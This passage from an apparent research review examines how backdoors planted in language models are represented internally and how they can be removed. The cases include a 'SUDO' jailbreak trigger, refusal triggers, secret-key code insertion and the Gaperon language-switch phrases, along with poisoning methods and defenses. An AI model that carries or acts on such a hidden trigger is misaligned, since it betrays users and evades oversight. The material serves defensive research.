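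The trigger's embeddings also seemed to matter. In a tiny model that Lamparth and Reuel trained on lists of positive and negative words, the trigger was a positive word, yet its activations formed a separate cluster after the first layer. They then tried to build a backdoor by hand in the original GPT-2 Medium by replacing the two feed-forward parts with simple linear maps. This raised trigger success from 0% to only 3%, or to 6% when they also copied part of a curse word's embedding into the embeddings of the trigger phrase. Trigger words like "albert" and "james" appear in ordinary text, so ordinary training would update their embeddings anyway.

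Another of Lamparth and Reuel's experiments suggests that the backdoor's location was partly due to chance. They planted the backdoor again with the feed-forward part of a single layer frozen. Trigger success reached only 12% to 14%, whether they froze layer 2 or one of the later layers (13, 16 or 22) that had seemed irrelevant to the finished backdoor. They explain that freezing a layer changes how training proceeds, so the backdoor may end up elsewhere. If so, finding a backdoor in one model's early layers is weak evidence of where the same behavior would be located in another model.

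### A few dozen attention heads

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote that removing about 3% of a model's attention heads reduces trigger success by more than 90%. The abstract of the version listed for ICML 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, repeats the figure.

They planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One made the model mislabel news articles of a certain category. Another made it refuse any request that began with "Current year: 2024". The third, a jailbreak, made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO". They fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them with the trigger.

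They used a form of activation patching to find the heads involved. They averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, copied the average into a run on an ordinary prompt, and measured how much more likely the backdoor response became. They ranked the heads by this effect and zeroed the outputs of the highest-ranked ones on triggered prompts. The table gives the trigger success rates.

| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 16 heads removed | 32 heads removed |
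|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong news label | 100% | 29% | 10% |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 76% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong news label | 92% | 60% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 79% | 67% | 54% |

The 90% figure holds for two of the six cases, both in Llama. In Qwen, removing 32 heads left the refusal backdoor almost intact. Even a head with a large individual effect could be dispensable. Copying in the output of one head near the top of Llama raised the probability of each refusal token by about 20%, but removing the four highest-ranked heads did not lower trigger success, so other components can evidently carry the signal when those heads are gone.

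However, the heads do carry a signal. Yu and colleagues summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads into one vector. When they added this vector to the residual stream at the best layer, the backdoor response appeared on 27% to 100% of prompts without a trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor. Vectors made from randomly chosen heads had little effect. Subtracting the vector on triggered prompts cut trigger success to below 5% for all three Llama backdoors, but only to 56% for the Qwen jailbreak.

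Yu and colleagues did not report how much removing heads harms ordinary ability. The replication *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, posted on the forum LessWrong, measured this for the refusal backdoor. It reproduced the original results fairly closely, then used another language model to sort the answers to 256 prompts into good, strange, wrong and refused. With 32 heads removed, Llama still refused about 99% of the time. Yu's measure put trigger success at 65% because it counted only one exact sentence and missed many close variants, such as "We are sorry". Removing the heads had mostly changed the wording of the refusals.

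On Qwen, removing heads restored some good answers to triggered prompts but made answers to ordinary prompts worse. The damage began with the second head removed, while trigger success began to fall only with the fourth. Both models also started refusing harmless requests that had no trigger. Removing heads never weakened the backdoor while leaving ordinary behavior intact, which is evidence against dedicated heads. The evidence is limited because setting a head to zero gives later layers a value they never normally receive, and replacing the output with its average might have done less damage. A backdoor that produces refusals is also especially likely to share components with ordinary refusal.

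The replication casts some doubt on Yu's strongest results too. Yu counted a jailbreak as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrases. Removing heads could therefore lower the success rate just by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, even if those heads had no special connection to the trigger. Similarly, a model that could no longer name a news category would count as having lost the mislabeling backdoor. Determining whether the heads were specific to the jailbreak and news backdoors would require running the same broad test of ordinary answers on those models.

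### Removing a direction from the weights

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, provide the best evidence so far that removal can be cheap. Their method removes a direction from what the model's layers can write to the residual stream. They start by averaging the activations at each layer over the model's responses to triggered prompts and over its responses to ordinary ones. The difference between the two averages, after some cleaning up, gives a direction b of length 1. If W is a matrix through which a layer writes its output, the simplest edit is

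W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

For any activation z, with or without the trigger, the new output W′z has no component along b, because bᵀW′ = bᵀW − (bᵀb)(bᵀW) = 0. This method, called weight orthogonalization, involves no training but requires knowing the trigger.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. In each model they planted six backdoors, pairing each of two triggers with three behaviors: an insult ("You are stupid!"), a refusal, and code with a secret key inserted. The full method reduced the average trigger success rate from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. They also tested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, common sense, science and following instructions, plus programming for the code backdoor. Scores fell by an average of 0.5% of their previous value in Gemma and 0.7% in Qwen. These tests cover a much wider range of abilities than those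 in the other language-model studies, and they suggest that the backdoor direction is used for little besides the backdoor.

When Kim and colleagues applied the simple edit to one of Gemma's insult backdoors, trigger success fell to 5.5% with a capability loss of only 0.3%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 14 percentage points. The backdoor direction overlapped with directions that the model uses to refuse such requests, so removing it also weakened refusal. Tests of knowledge and mathematics alone would have wrongly suggested that the direction served only the backdoor.

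The full method works around this overlap. It finds four directions associated with refusal and lets u be the part of b at right angles to all of them. The edit becomes

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

This still removes the component along b, since bᵀu = ‖u‖², but it leaves each layer's output along the refusal directions unchanged. A further correction compensates for edits to earlier layers. With both changes, the rise in harmful answers for the same insult backdoor shrank to about 6 points, and the trigger worked 3% of the time. Protecting a single refusal direction had left the rise at nearly 12 points, so the overlap was spread over several directions.

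The overlap also depended on the behavior. The refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove and kept success rates of up to 15.5% in Qwen. This makes sense, because the method had to preserve refusal and remove it at the same time. The code backdoors disappeared completely in both models, with a capability loss of 0.2% to 1.3% and hardly any rise in the share of harmful requests answered. Of all the results on language models, those for the code backdoors come closest to showing a dedicated component.

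But finding a direction specific to the backdoor does not show that the backdoor has its own parameters. The edit changed both the attention and the feed-forward output matrices in every layer from 12 to 34, and it does not identify any neuron or head that belongs to the backdoor. The direction also mixes detecting the trigger with writing the response, because Kim and colleagues averaged over the model's responses, and an insult differs from a helpful answer whether or not a trigger caused it.

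Gradient locality holds for directions as well as single weights, so a dedicated direction could still be enough for it if activations on ordinary text never have a component along b. Kim and colleagues did not test this condition. Their construction makes b orthogonal to the average ordinary activation, but activations on individual ordinary prompts may still have a component along it.

### Whether neurons have single jobs

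How likely a backdoor is to have its own neurons depends partly on how networks use neurons in general. The standard view is that few neurons have only one function. Anthropic (2023) called neurons with several unrelated functions polysemantic and gave the example of a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns can overlap. The overlap does little harm when the features rarely occur together, as should be the case for a backdoor trigger, which is rare by design. If superposition is common, we should expect a backdoor to use neurons that also serve ordinary inputs. Deleting those neurons should then harm performance on ordinary inputs, and ordinary training would produce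 gradients for them. The backdoor could still have its own pattern across these neurons, and therefore its own direction.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says the exact numbers depend on what counts as one job.

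Cammarata also describes how neurons acquire additional uses. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". When a network has little room, its neurons cover broader categories, such as cars in general, instead of combining unrelated things, and they divide into narrower ones, such as particular kinds of car, when there is more room.

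This makes dedicated backdoor neurons more plausible, especially in large networks, where a narrow neuron might respond only to the trigger. Such neurons would fit the finding that the Sleeper Agents backdoors lasted longest in the largest models. But a backdoor could also use a neuron that already has a related function. A backdoor triggered by the year 2024 might use a neuron that responds to recent dates, and ordinary text about recent events would then keep that neuron active. Even a neuron with a single function may not be dedicated to the backdoor. If it only promotes refusals, a refusal backdoor and ordinary safety behavior would both use it.

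Researchers could also miss a neuron's role in a backdoor because they infer its function from the texts that activate it, and a sample of ordinary text will not contain a secret trigger. The neuron could have a different, obvious function on that sample. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responded to Goodfire's work by asking which prompts researchers should use to judge neurons. For backdoors, the choice of prompts may determine which function researchers find.

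Other recent work measures how many neurons matter at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons describe its computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested a mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, and the loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5%, though this was about twenty times as many neurons.

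Most neurons therefore contribute little to any given token, especially in larger models. But the idleness argument depends on neurons that stay idle on every token of the training data. A neuron that matters for only one token in a thousand still gets gradient from about a thousand tokens in a training run of a million. Sparse activity makes it easier for a neuron to stay idle throughout training, but it doesn't show that any neuron does.

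In November 2026, Anthropic published its own reassessment of neurons, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). It examined both what makes a neuron fire and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream is always a multiple of one fixed vector, no matter which inputs activate it. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's claim that neurons are easier to understand than researchers had thought.

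The result may, however, be evidence against dedicated backdoor neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. A backdoor whose response included the name could use this neuron too and would need only a new way to activate it. If most output neurons work like this, a planted behavior has little need for output neurons of its own, and any dedicated neurons are more likely to be among those that recognize the trigger.

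In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, some of which had planted backdoors, with those of the same models before fine-tuning. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining, the initial training on general text. A backdoor made this way would start from neurons that already served other functions.

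## Evidence that backdoors run on components the model already uses

Models that learned their backdoors during pretraining seem to run them on ordinary components, and this is the strongest evidence for reuse. Components are still forming during pretraining, so separate ones could have formed for the trigger. Reuse is not very surprising when fine-tuning adds a backdoor to a finished network, because the components already exist.

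### A language switch learned in pretraining

Gaperon is a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained mostly on English and French. Its developers put two harmless backdoors into the pretraining data. The Latin-sounding phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the models continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue it in German. According to *Gaperon* (2025), each trigger had 25,600 training examples, and the largest model switched to French on 99.3% of prompts with the French trigger and to German on 99.0% of prompts with the German one.

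The models also write French without the trigger when the preceding text is in French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the models use the same attention heads to process the trigger and ordinary French text. The researchers split 1,000 English passages into an opening and a continuation and used another model to translate both parts.

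To find the heads that respond to the trigger, they gave the model an English opening followed by either the real trigger or a made-up Latin phrase of the same length. They averaged each head's output over the runs with the real trigger, copied this average into a run with a made-up phrase, and measured how much more likely the first token of the French continuation became. To find the ordinary language heads, they used no triggers and copied each head's average output from runs with a French opening into runs with an English opening, then measured the probability of the first French token again. They did the same for German.

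They kept the ten heads with the largest effects from each experiment and compared the two sets using the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items they contain in total:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two sets of ten heads that share x heads have a Jaccard index of x/(20 − x). In the 8B model, the index was 0.33 for French (five shared heads) and 0.43 for German (six). Across all three model sizes, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. Two random sets of ten would have an expected index below 0.01, or less than 0.2 shared heads.

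The overlap between ordinary languages is a better baseline than chance. In the 8B model, the top ten heads for any two of French, German, Italian and Spanish had an index of 0.33 to 0.67. The trigger heads therefore overlapped with the ordinary heads for the same language about as much as the heads for the less similar pairs of languages overlapped with each other. Gaperon has no triggers for Italian or Spanish, so the backdoors are unlikely to have produced the heads that these languages share with French and German.

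Gradient locality could still protect a backdoor that uses a shared head if the backdoor sends its signal along a direction that ordinary text never uses. Lasnier and colleagues took the head with the most overlap in each model and compared its average output after a trigger with its average output after ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. The similarity between French and German outputs was close to zero. In most cases, the head added a similar signal for French whether a trigger or French text had caused it.

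### Limits of the overlap result

Both patching experiments measured the probability of the first French or German token. A head that promotes French late in the network will score highly in both, even if the model recognizes the trigger and ordinary French text in completely different ways. The overlap is therefore better evidence that the backdoor shares its output components than that it shares its trigger detector. This fits the three-stage path that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced for the French trigger in the 8B model.

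Between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not on the matching list of language heads. Some may be used only for the trigger, while others may have narrowly missed the cutoff.

Removing the shared heads had different effects in German and French. Lasnier and colleagues compared it with removing the same number of random heads, using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. For German, removing the shared heads did more damage in all three models, both after a trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, it made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models several ways to produce French, so other heads can take over. The German results thus show that the backdoor and ordinary behavior depend on the same heads, while the French results show only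 that the shared heads can contribute to both.

A backdoor that switches languages is also relatively likely to reuse components the model already has, because the models already write both languages and have heads that help choose between them. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing components in the same way.

### Sharing between different backdoors

If backdoors run on existing components, different backdoors may use the same ones. In Gaperon, the overlap (Jaccard index) between the French and German trigger heads rose with model size, from 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.33 in the 8B and 0.43 in the 24B. *LLM Forensics* found a similar trend in sparse-autoencoder features that reliably detected a trigger. No feature detected both triggers in the 1B model, but in the 8B model, 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared had features that did. This counts against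 the idea that larger models use their extra capacity to give each backdoor its own components. However, both triggers are strings of unusual Latin words, and the comparison prompts did not include fake Latin phrases, so some of the shared features may simply respond to odd Latin.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, compared backdoors with less in common. They trained three copies of Qwen3-8B, each with a different backdoor. One copy complied with harmful requests, one answered "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and one refused to work without a password. For each copy, they listed the ten sparse-autoencoder features whose activations differed most from the original model's on the same triggered prompts. Out of about 65,000 features, five appeared on at least two of the three lists.

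They then tested these five features on four other backdoors. Suppressing one of them reduced trigger success by 96% for a backdoor that made the model mislabel the sentiment of movie reviews, by 79% for one that made it give dangerous advice when the prompt named a certain country, and by 44% for one that made it refuse harmless requests. But suppressing the same feature reduced the "watching" backdoor's success by only 8%, and none of the five worked against every backdoor.

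Mahmoud and colleagues also amplified the features on ordinary prompts, and amplifying one feature produced the wrong sentiment label 89% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because amplifying a direction they built from general yes/no questions, such as "Are you a trustworthy AI?", produced the wrong label 100% of the time. Amplifying any of many different directions would probably flip a two-way choice. The feature lists may also overlap partly because the "watching" and password backdoors were both compared on grade-school math problems.

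Mahmoud and colleagues tried to stop backdoors from forming by suppressing the five features' directions while the model trained on the poisoned data. On Qwen3-8B, the harmful-request backdoor then succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 95% after normal training, and the "watching" backdoor succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 100%. Backdoors therefore tend to form along these directions when they are available. The sparse autoencoders had been trained in advance on ordinary models, so the directions were probably in use before any backdoor existed. The study did not test whether training on a known trigger weakens an unknown backdoor.

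The five shared features had little effect on one backdoor. The model had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israeli content, and it favored Israel in unrelated answers when the prompt gave that year. The only two features that consistently controlled this backdoor were specialized for Hebrew text and content related to Israel. Although this backdoor had little in common with the others, it seems to have used components that also serve ordinary text.

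### Training against one backdoor to weaken another

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested directly whether training against one backdoor affects others. They planted eight backdoors together in two sizes of Llama model and two sizes of Qwen model. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to uppercase or lowercase, and two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was a string of three rare words. They also planted all but the language-switching backdoors in the 1B and 8B Gaperon models.

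They then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the training texts and left the rest of each text unchanged, so the model learned to continue as if the trigger were not there. Training lasted 20 steps of about 4 million tokens each. A control run used the same kind of text with no triggers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the German trigger or either of the case triggers also suppressed the French backdoor, but training against the "Bob" trigger left it nearly unchanged. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing the lowercase backdoor weakened both language backdoors, even though the model had learned them during pretraining and the lowercase one later. The control run on Llama did not weaken any of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain these effects.

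The fixed sentences mostly survived when the model learned to ignore other kinds of trigger. This would make sense if a fixed sentence needs only a few components of its own, while changing the language or case of a whole text uses more general machinery. But removing the fixed-sentence backdoors had some effect on the others, so they were not completely isolated.

Bouger and colleagues also measured how much removing each backdoor changed the activations of every attention head and feed-forward layer. Removing backdoor A also suppressed backdoor B when it changed each component's activations on B's trigger about as much as removing B did. The more the two sets of changes differed, the more often B's trigger tended to still work, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this correlation is expected because a model that ignores the French trigger processes the prompt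 much like ordinary English, whichever training made it ignore the trigger. The correlation therefore doesn't show that similar internal changes caused the suppression.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to defend against backdoors whose triggers the defender does not know. They started with models that put "Aha" before their answers when a trigger appeared. They planted two new backdoors, both with the response "What can I say", and then trained the models to answer normally when the new triggers appeared. The table compares this method with fine-tuning on ordinary data, using the original backdoor's success rate averaged over three kinds of trigger.

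| Model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After planting and removing new backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 41% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 90% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 90% | 4% |

Training on known triggers weakened unknown backdoors far more than ordinary training did. Accuracy on the sentiment task the models were trained for hardly changed.

The method partly creates the sharing it exploits. While planting the new backdoors, Lin and colleagues added a loss term that pulled the final-layer activations for the two new triggers together. In their examples, the old trigger then produced "What can I say" instead of its original response, so the new backdoors had taken it over. In Qwen, the layer whose attention heads mattered most for the old trigger also changed from 18 to 4. Other training can evidently redirect a backdoor easily, but this does not show that the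 old and new backdoors would have used the same components without the added loss term.

### What isolated circuits would predict

When Bouger and colleagues removed the "Bob" backdoor, the success rates of the other backdoors stayed roughly the same, but they changed when the team removed the German or case backdoor. If each backdoor had its own components, which stayed idle unless its own trigger appeared, then by the dot-product rule, training the model to ignore the German trigger would have left the French backdoor's success rate unchanged.

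These results rule out completely isolated circuits for many pairs of backdoors, but several backdoors could still share components that are inactive on ordinary text. For example, the network might have one detector for strings of rare words that don't fit the sentence. Training against any one of the triggers would change this detector, but the control run would leave it unchanged because ordinary text contains few such strings. That would explain why all the backdoors survived the control run.

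Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity of their triggers could explain part of the effect. To test this, they gave the positive-text backdoor a trigger of ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor still noticeably weakened the French backdoor, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the positive-text one. The form of the trigger therefore does not explain the whole effect, although a single pair of backdoors is limited evidence.

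Backdoors can thus share components with each other without sharing them with ordinary behavior, and only the second kind of sharing guarantees that the components are active during ordinary training. The Gaperon heads are better evidence of that kind, because the model also uses them for ordinary French and German text.

### Whether sharing depends on the type of backdoor

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planting a backdoor in a classifier. For example, a backdoor might make the model label any movie review positive if it contains a trigger. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to negative reviews and relabels them positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to reviews that are already positive, so every label is correct, and the model learns to associate the trigger with positive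 reviews.

For each backdoor, Zeng and colleagues ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. This gives four conditions, which they label CC (clean model, no trigger), CT (clean model, trigger), PC (poisoned model, no trigger) and PT (poisoned model, trigger). In each, they measured the margin g, the logit of the attacker's label minus that of the original label. The part of the shift that requires both the poisoned weights and the trigger is

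I = (g_PT − g_PC) − (g_CT − g_CC).

The first bracket is the trigger's effect in the poisoned model, and the second is its effect in the clean one. For a phrase-triggered, dirty-label backdoor in Gemma-2-9B, the total shift was 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and their interaction for 18.2. One would expect this of any working backdoor, whatever components it uses.

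Zeng and colleagues selected the sparse-autoencoder features that contributed most to the shift and sorted them into four types by their average activation in each condition. The table shows an example of each type and how common it was across 54 combinations of model, dataset, trigger and attack.

| Feature type | CC | CT | PC | PT | Share in dirty-label attacks | Share in clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
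| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 47% | 21% |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 26% | 21% |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 19% | 46% |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 8% | 12% |

Interaction features are nearly inactive in the poisoned model unless the input contains the trigger, so they are the best candidates for components dedicated to the backdoor. The other types are generally active in the poisoned model even without the trigger, so ordinary training can affect them. These other types made up 53% of the features in dirty-label attacks and 79% in clean-label attacks, where the training data contained no wrong labels. In both kinds of attack, therefore, the backdoor commonly shared features with the model's ordinary processing.

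This difference fits the idea that contrasting examples teach a network to separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones. Unlike clean-label attacks, dirty-label attacks provide such examples, because they give similar reviews opposite labels depending on whether the trigger is present. However, the experiments covered only planted backdoors, mostly in classification tasks.

The categories measure sharing only roughly. The "mixed" category includes every feature that does not meet the criteria for another type, which probably inflates its share. Conversely, some interaction features may have ordinary uses. If the backdoor makes a model label business news as sports, a feature that normally responds to sports would be silent on business articles and switch on when the trigger appeared. It would look isolated in all four conditions, even though every normal sports article activates it. The 47%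 figure is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how many of these features are dedicated to dirty-label backdoors.

Existing defenses also worked differently on the two kinds of attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, two defenses reduced the average success rate of dirty-label backdoors to 17% and 16% but left clean-label backdoors at around 90%. A third reduced clean-label backdoors to 31% but left dirty-label ones at 92%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the different mixes of features. This is plausible, but they did not show that changing the mix changes which defense works.

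### Why shared components can survive training

Ordinary training does not necessarily destroy a backdoor, even if ordinary text activates the components it runs on. Training can instead maintain the components that the backdoor shares with ordinary behavior, as with the code backdoor.

The Gaperon heads that promote German are another example. If the training data includes German text, weakening these heads makes the model's predictions worse, so training tends to preserve them. If the data is all English, the model already continues in English, and most of its errors are in choosing the next English word. Correcting those errors need not change how the heads respond to a signal for German. In either case, the trigger can still work through these heads.

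The same reasoning applies to refusals. Like Kim and colleagues, Mahmoud and colleagues found refusal backdoors harder to suppress than most others, probably because they overlap with ordinary safety mechanisms. Safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests has to keep those mechanisms working, so it could also maintain a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests.

When a backdoor shares a component with normal behavior, training that requires the component to behave differently can weaken the backdoor too. For example, training Gaperon to answer German questions in English would tend to suppress the heads that promote German, which would probably make the German trigger less reliable.

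Lin and colleagues' results also show that the components producing a backdoor's output do not alone determine whether it survives ordinary fine-tuning. In Mistral, all three triggers caused the same behavior, the added "Aha", and initially worked at least 90% of the time. After fine-tuning, the success rate was 2% for the single token "cf", 23% for the phrase "Current year 2024" and 100% for a passage from Shakespeare. If the three backdoors used the same components to produce "Aha", the difference must come from how the model recognized the triggers or passed on their signals. However, the backdoors came from separate training runs, so chance may also have contributed.

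## The view that only trigger detection is separate

A backdoor could have its own trigger detector and still produce its behavior with components that the network uses all the time. Evidence for dedicated components and evidence for shared ones would then concern different parts of the same backdoor.

In the simplest version, the detector adds a signal to the residual stream. If h is the stream without the detector's contribution, later layers receive

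h′ = h + s·u,

where u is a fixed direction and s is close to 1 if the trigger is present and close to 0 if it is not. These later layers are the output machinery, and they process h′ like any other activation. Only the components that compute s belong to the backdoor.

This view combines the claim that detection and output happen in different components with the claim that the detecting components do nothing else. The evidence for the first claim is much better than the evidence for the second.

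### Three stages in Gaperon-8B

The most detailed evidence comes from the French trigger in Gaperon-8B, which learned to switch languages during pretraining. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and splits the trigger into nine tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* traced the trigger's effect with activation patching. The researchers defined D as the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. They ran the model on a triggered prompt, ran it again with noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, and then restored one component's original activation in the noisy run. The component's share of the effect is

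(D_restored − D_noisy) / (D_triggered − D_noisy).

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the trigger into the position of its last token, the only position from which the model can attend to the whole prompt. No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the team shuffled the nine tokens, the heads' effects fell to nearly zero. Reordering the three words while keeping each one intact mattered much less. Four of the five other word orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 70% of the time. The model apparently assembles each word from its pieces and then detects that all three are present, in almost any order. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the trigger's representation forms early in all three sizes of Gaperon, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

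The signal then crosses the middle layers in a form that probes for French do not detect. The team trained these linear probes on 30 pairs of sentences to tell French from English at each layer. The probes classified ordinary French text as French throughout, but they classified triggered prompts as English in most of the middle and late layers and as French only at the very end. Corrupting the last trigger position at any one layer still removed about 95% or more of the trigger's effect, so the signal was present all along.

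The researchers suggest that the signal travels at right angles to the direction that separates French from English, but they caution that when they computed that direction from each sentence pair, the results agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the French direction is poorly defined, so there is no stable direction for the signal to be at right angles to. The probes may also have missed the signal for a simpler reason. They were trained on sentences already written in French, whereas a triggered prompt is English text followed by Latin, and only the continuation will be French. Testing the probes on English prompts that ask for a French translation would show whether they miss the trigger in particular or any upcoming change of language.

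The feed-forward part of the last layer converts the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 accounts for another 22%, but its contribution varied widely between prompts, and the team could not establish what it does.

Detection and output are clearly separate stages in the circuit, but it is still unclear whether either stage is dedicated to the trigger or shared with other behaviors. The heads that assemble the trigger's words may well do the same for other rare words. Ordinary French text passes through the last feed-forward layer, but that layer has thousands of neurons, and the researchers did not compare those that respond to the trigger with those that respond to French. The overlap between trigger heads and ordinary French heads is better evidence of sharing. Lasnier and colleagues found the clearest overlap in heads from layers 27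 and 30, but in the circuit study only about 16% of the effect remains for everything besides the last feed-forward layer and layer 17's attention. The teams used different control prompts and measures of French, so it is uncertain how much these shared heads contribute.

### Features that detect and features that control

Corrupting the last trigger position stops the language switch, but it can also make the model write nonsense. *LLM Forensics* used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller directions at that position and distinguished features that detect the trigger from features that control the behavior.

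The researchers scored detection with

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where R is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active, and P is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts rather than controls. The controls were translation requests and ordinary pretraining text. A perfect detector scores 1. To count as controlling the behavior, a feature had to pass a causal test. Either removing it from triggered prompts stopped the language switch (ablation), or adding its direction to ordinary English prompts caused the switch (steering).

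The table shows results from layer 15 of Gaperon-8B. Each row comes from one autoencoder, trained on the layer's residual stream, attention output, or feed-forward output. Ablation removed up to ten features at once. The last two columns give the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in the trigger's language, with the autoencoder in place.

| Trigger | Where the features are | Best F1 | Switch after steering | Switch before ablation | Switch after ablation |
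|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French | Feed-forward output | 1.000 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| French | Residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| German | Attention output | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
| German | Feed-forward output | 1.000 | 0% | 91% | 95% |
| German | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

The attention and feed-forward features detected the triggers perfectly, but changing them had almost no effect on the output. Such a feature could be used to detect the trigger reliably, but deleting it would leave the backdoor intact. The residual-stream features passed both causal tests for French but only the ablation test for German.

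The French steering result is fragile. It came from one of four residual-stream autoencoders that the team trained at this layer with different settings, and steering with the other three produced French at most 4% of the time. The autoencoders were also trained on far more triggered text than the model was, since triggers appeared in about 1% of their training examples.

The researchers attribute the weaker German results to the small amount of German in Gaperon's training data, which was less than 1%, but another of their results makes this doubtful. When they added a single residual-stream feature from an autoencoder trained on text without triggers, the model continued 93% of ordinary prompts in German. The model therefore has a direction that reliably starts German, but it was not among the features they selected for detecting the trigger. We should expect this if the trigger's signal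 comes first, and separate, ordinary components then turn it into German.

In the residual-stream autoencoder from the table, the same feature was the best detector of both triggers. Since it is active for both, the language the model writes in must depend on more than whether the feature is active, perhaps on other features or on how strongly this one is active.

### The same division in other behaviors

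Refusal is also a conditional behavior, though developers train it openly. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, studied how models get from recognizing a sensitive request to refusing it. In an earlier study, Frank had found that linear probes could detect political sensitivity in the internal representations of four models with at least 94% accuracy. Yet one of the models produced propaganda in 94% of the sampled answers, while another answered accurately in 88%. Models can therefore detect the same thing and connect it to different behaviors.

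In Qwen3-8B, the detection signal forms in layers 15 and 16. A layer-17 head, which Frank calls a gate, passes it on, and later heads strengthen it. The gate contributes less than 1% of the final push toward refusal, so a search for the heads that most directly promote refusal would miss it. But disabling the gate weakened five of the six later heads that Frank tested. The stages came in a similar order in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, but in different layers.

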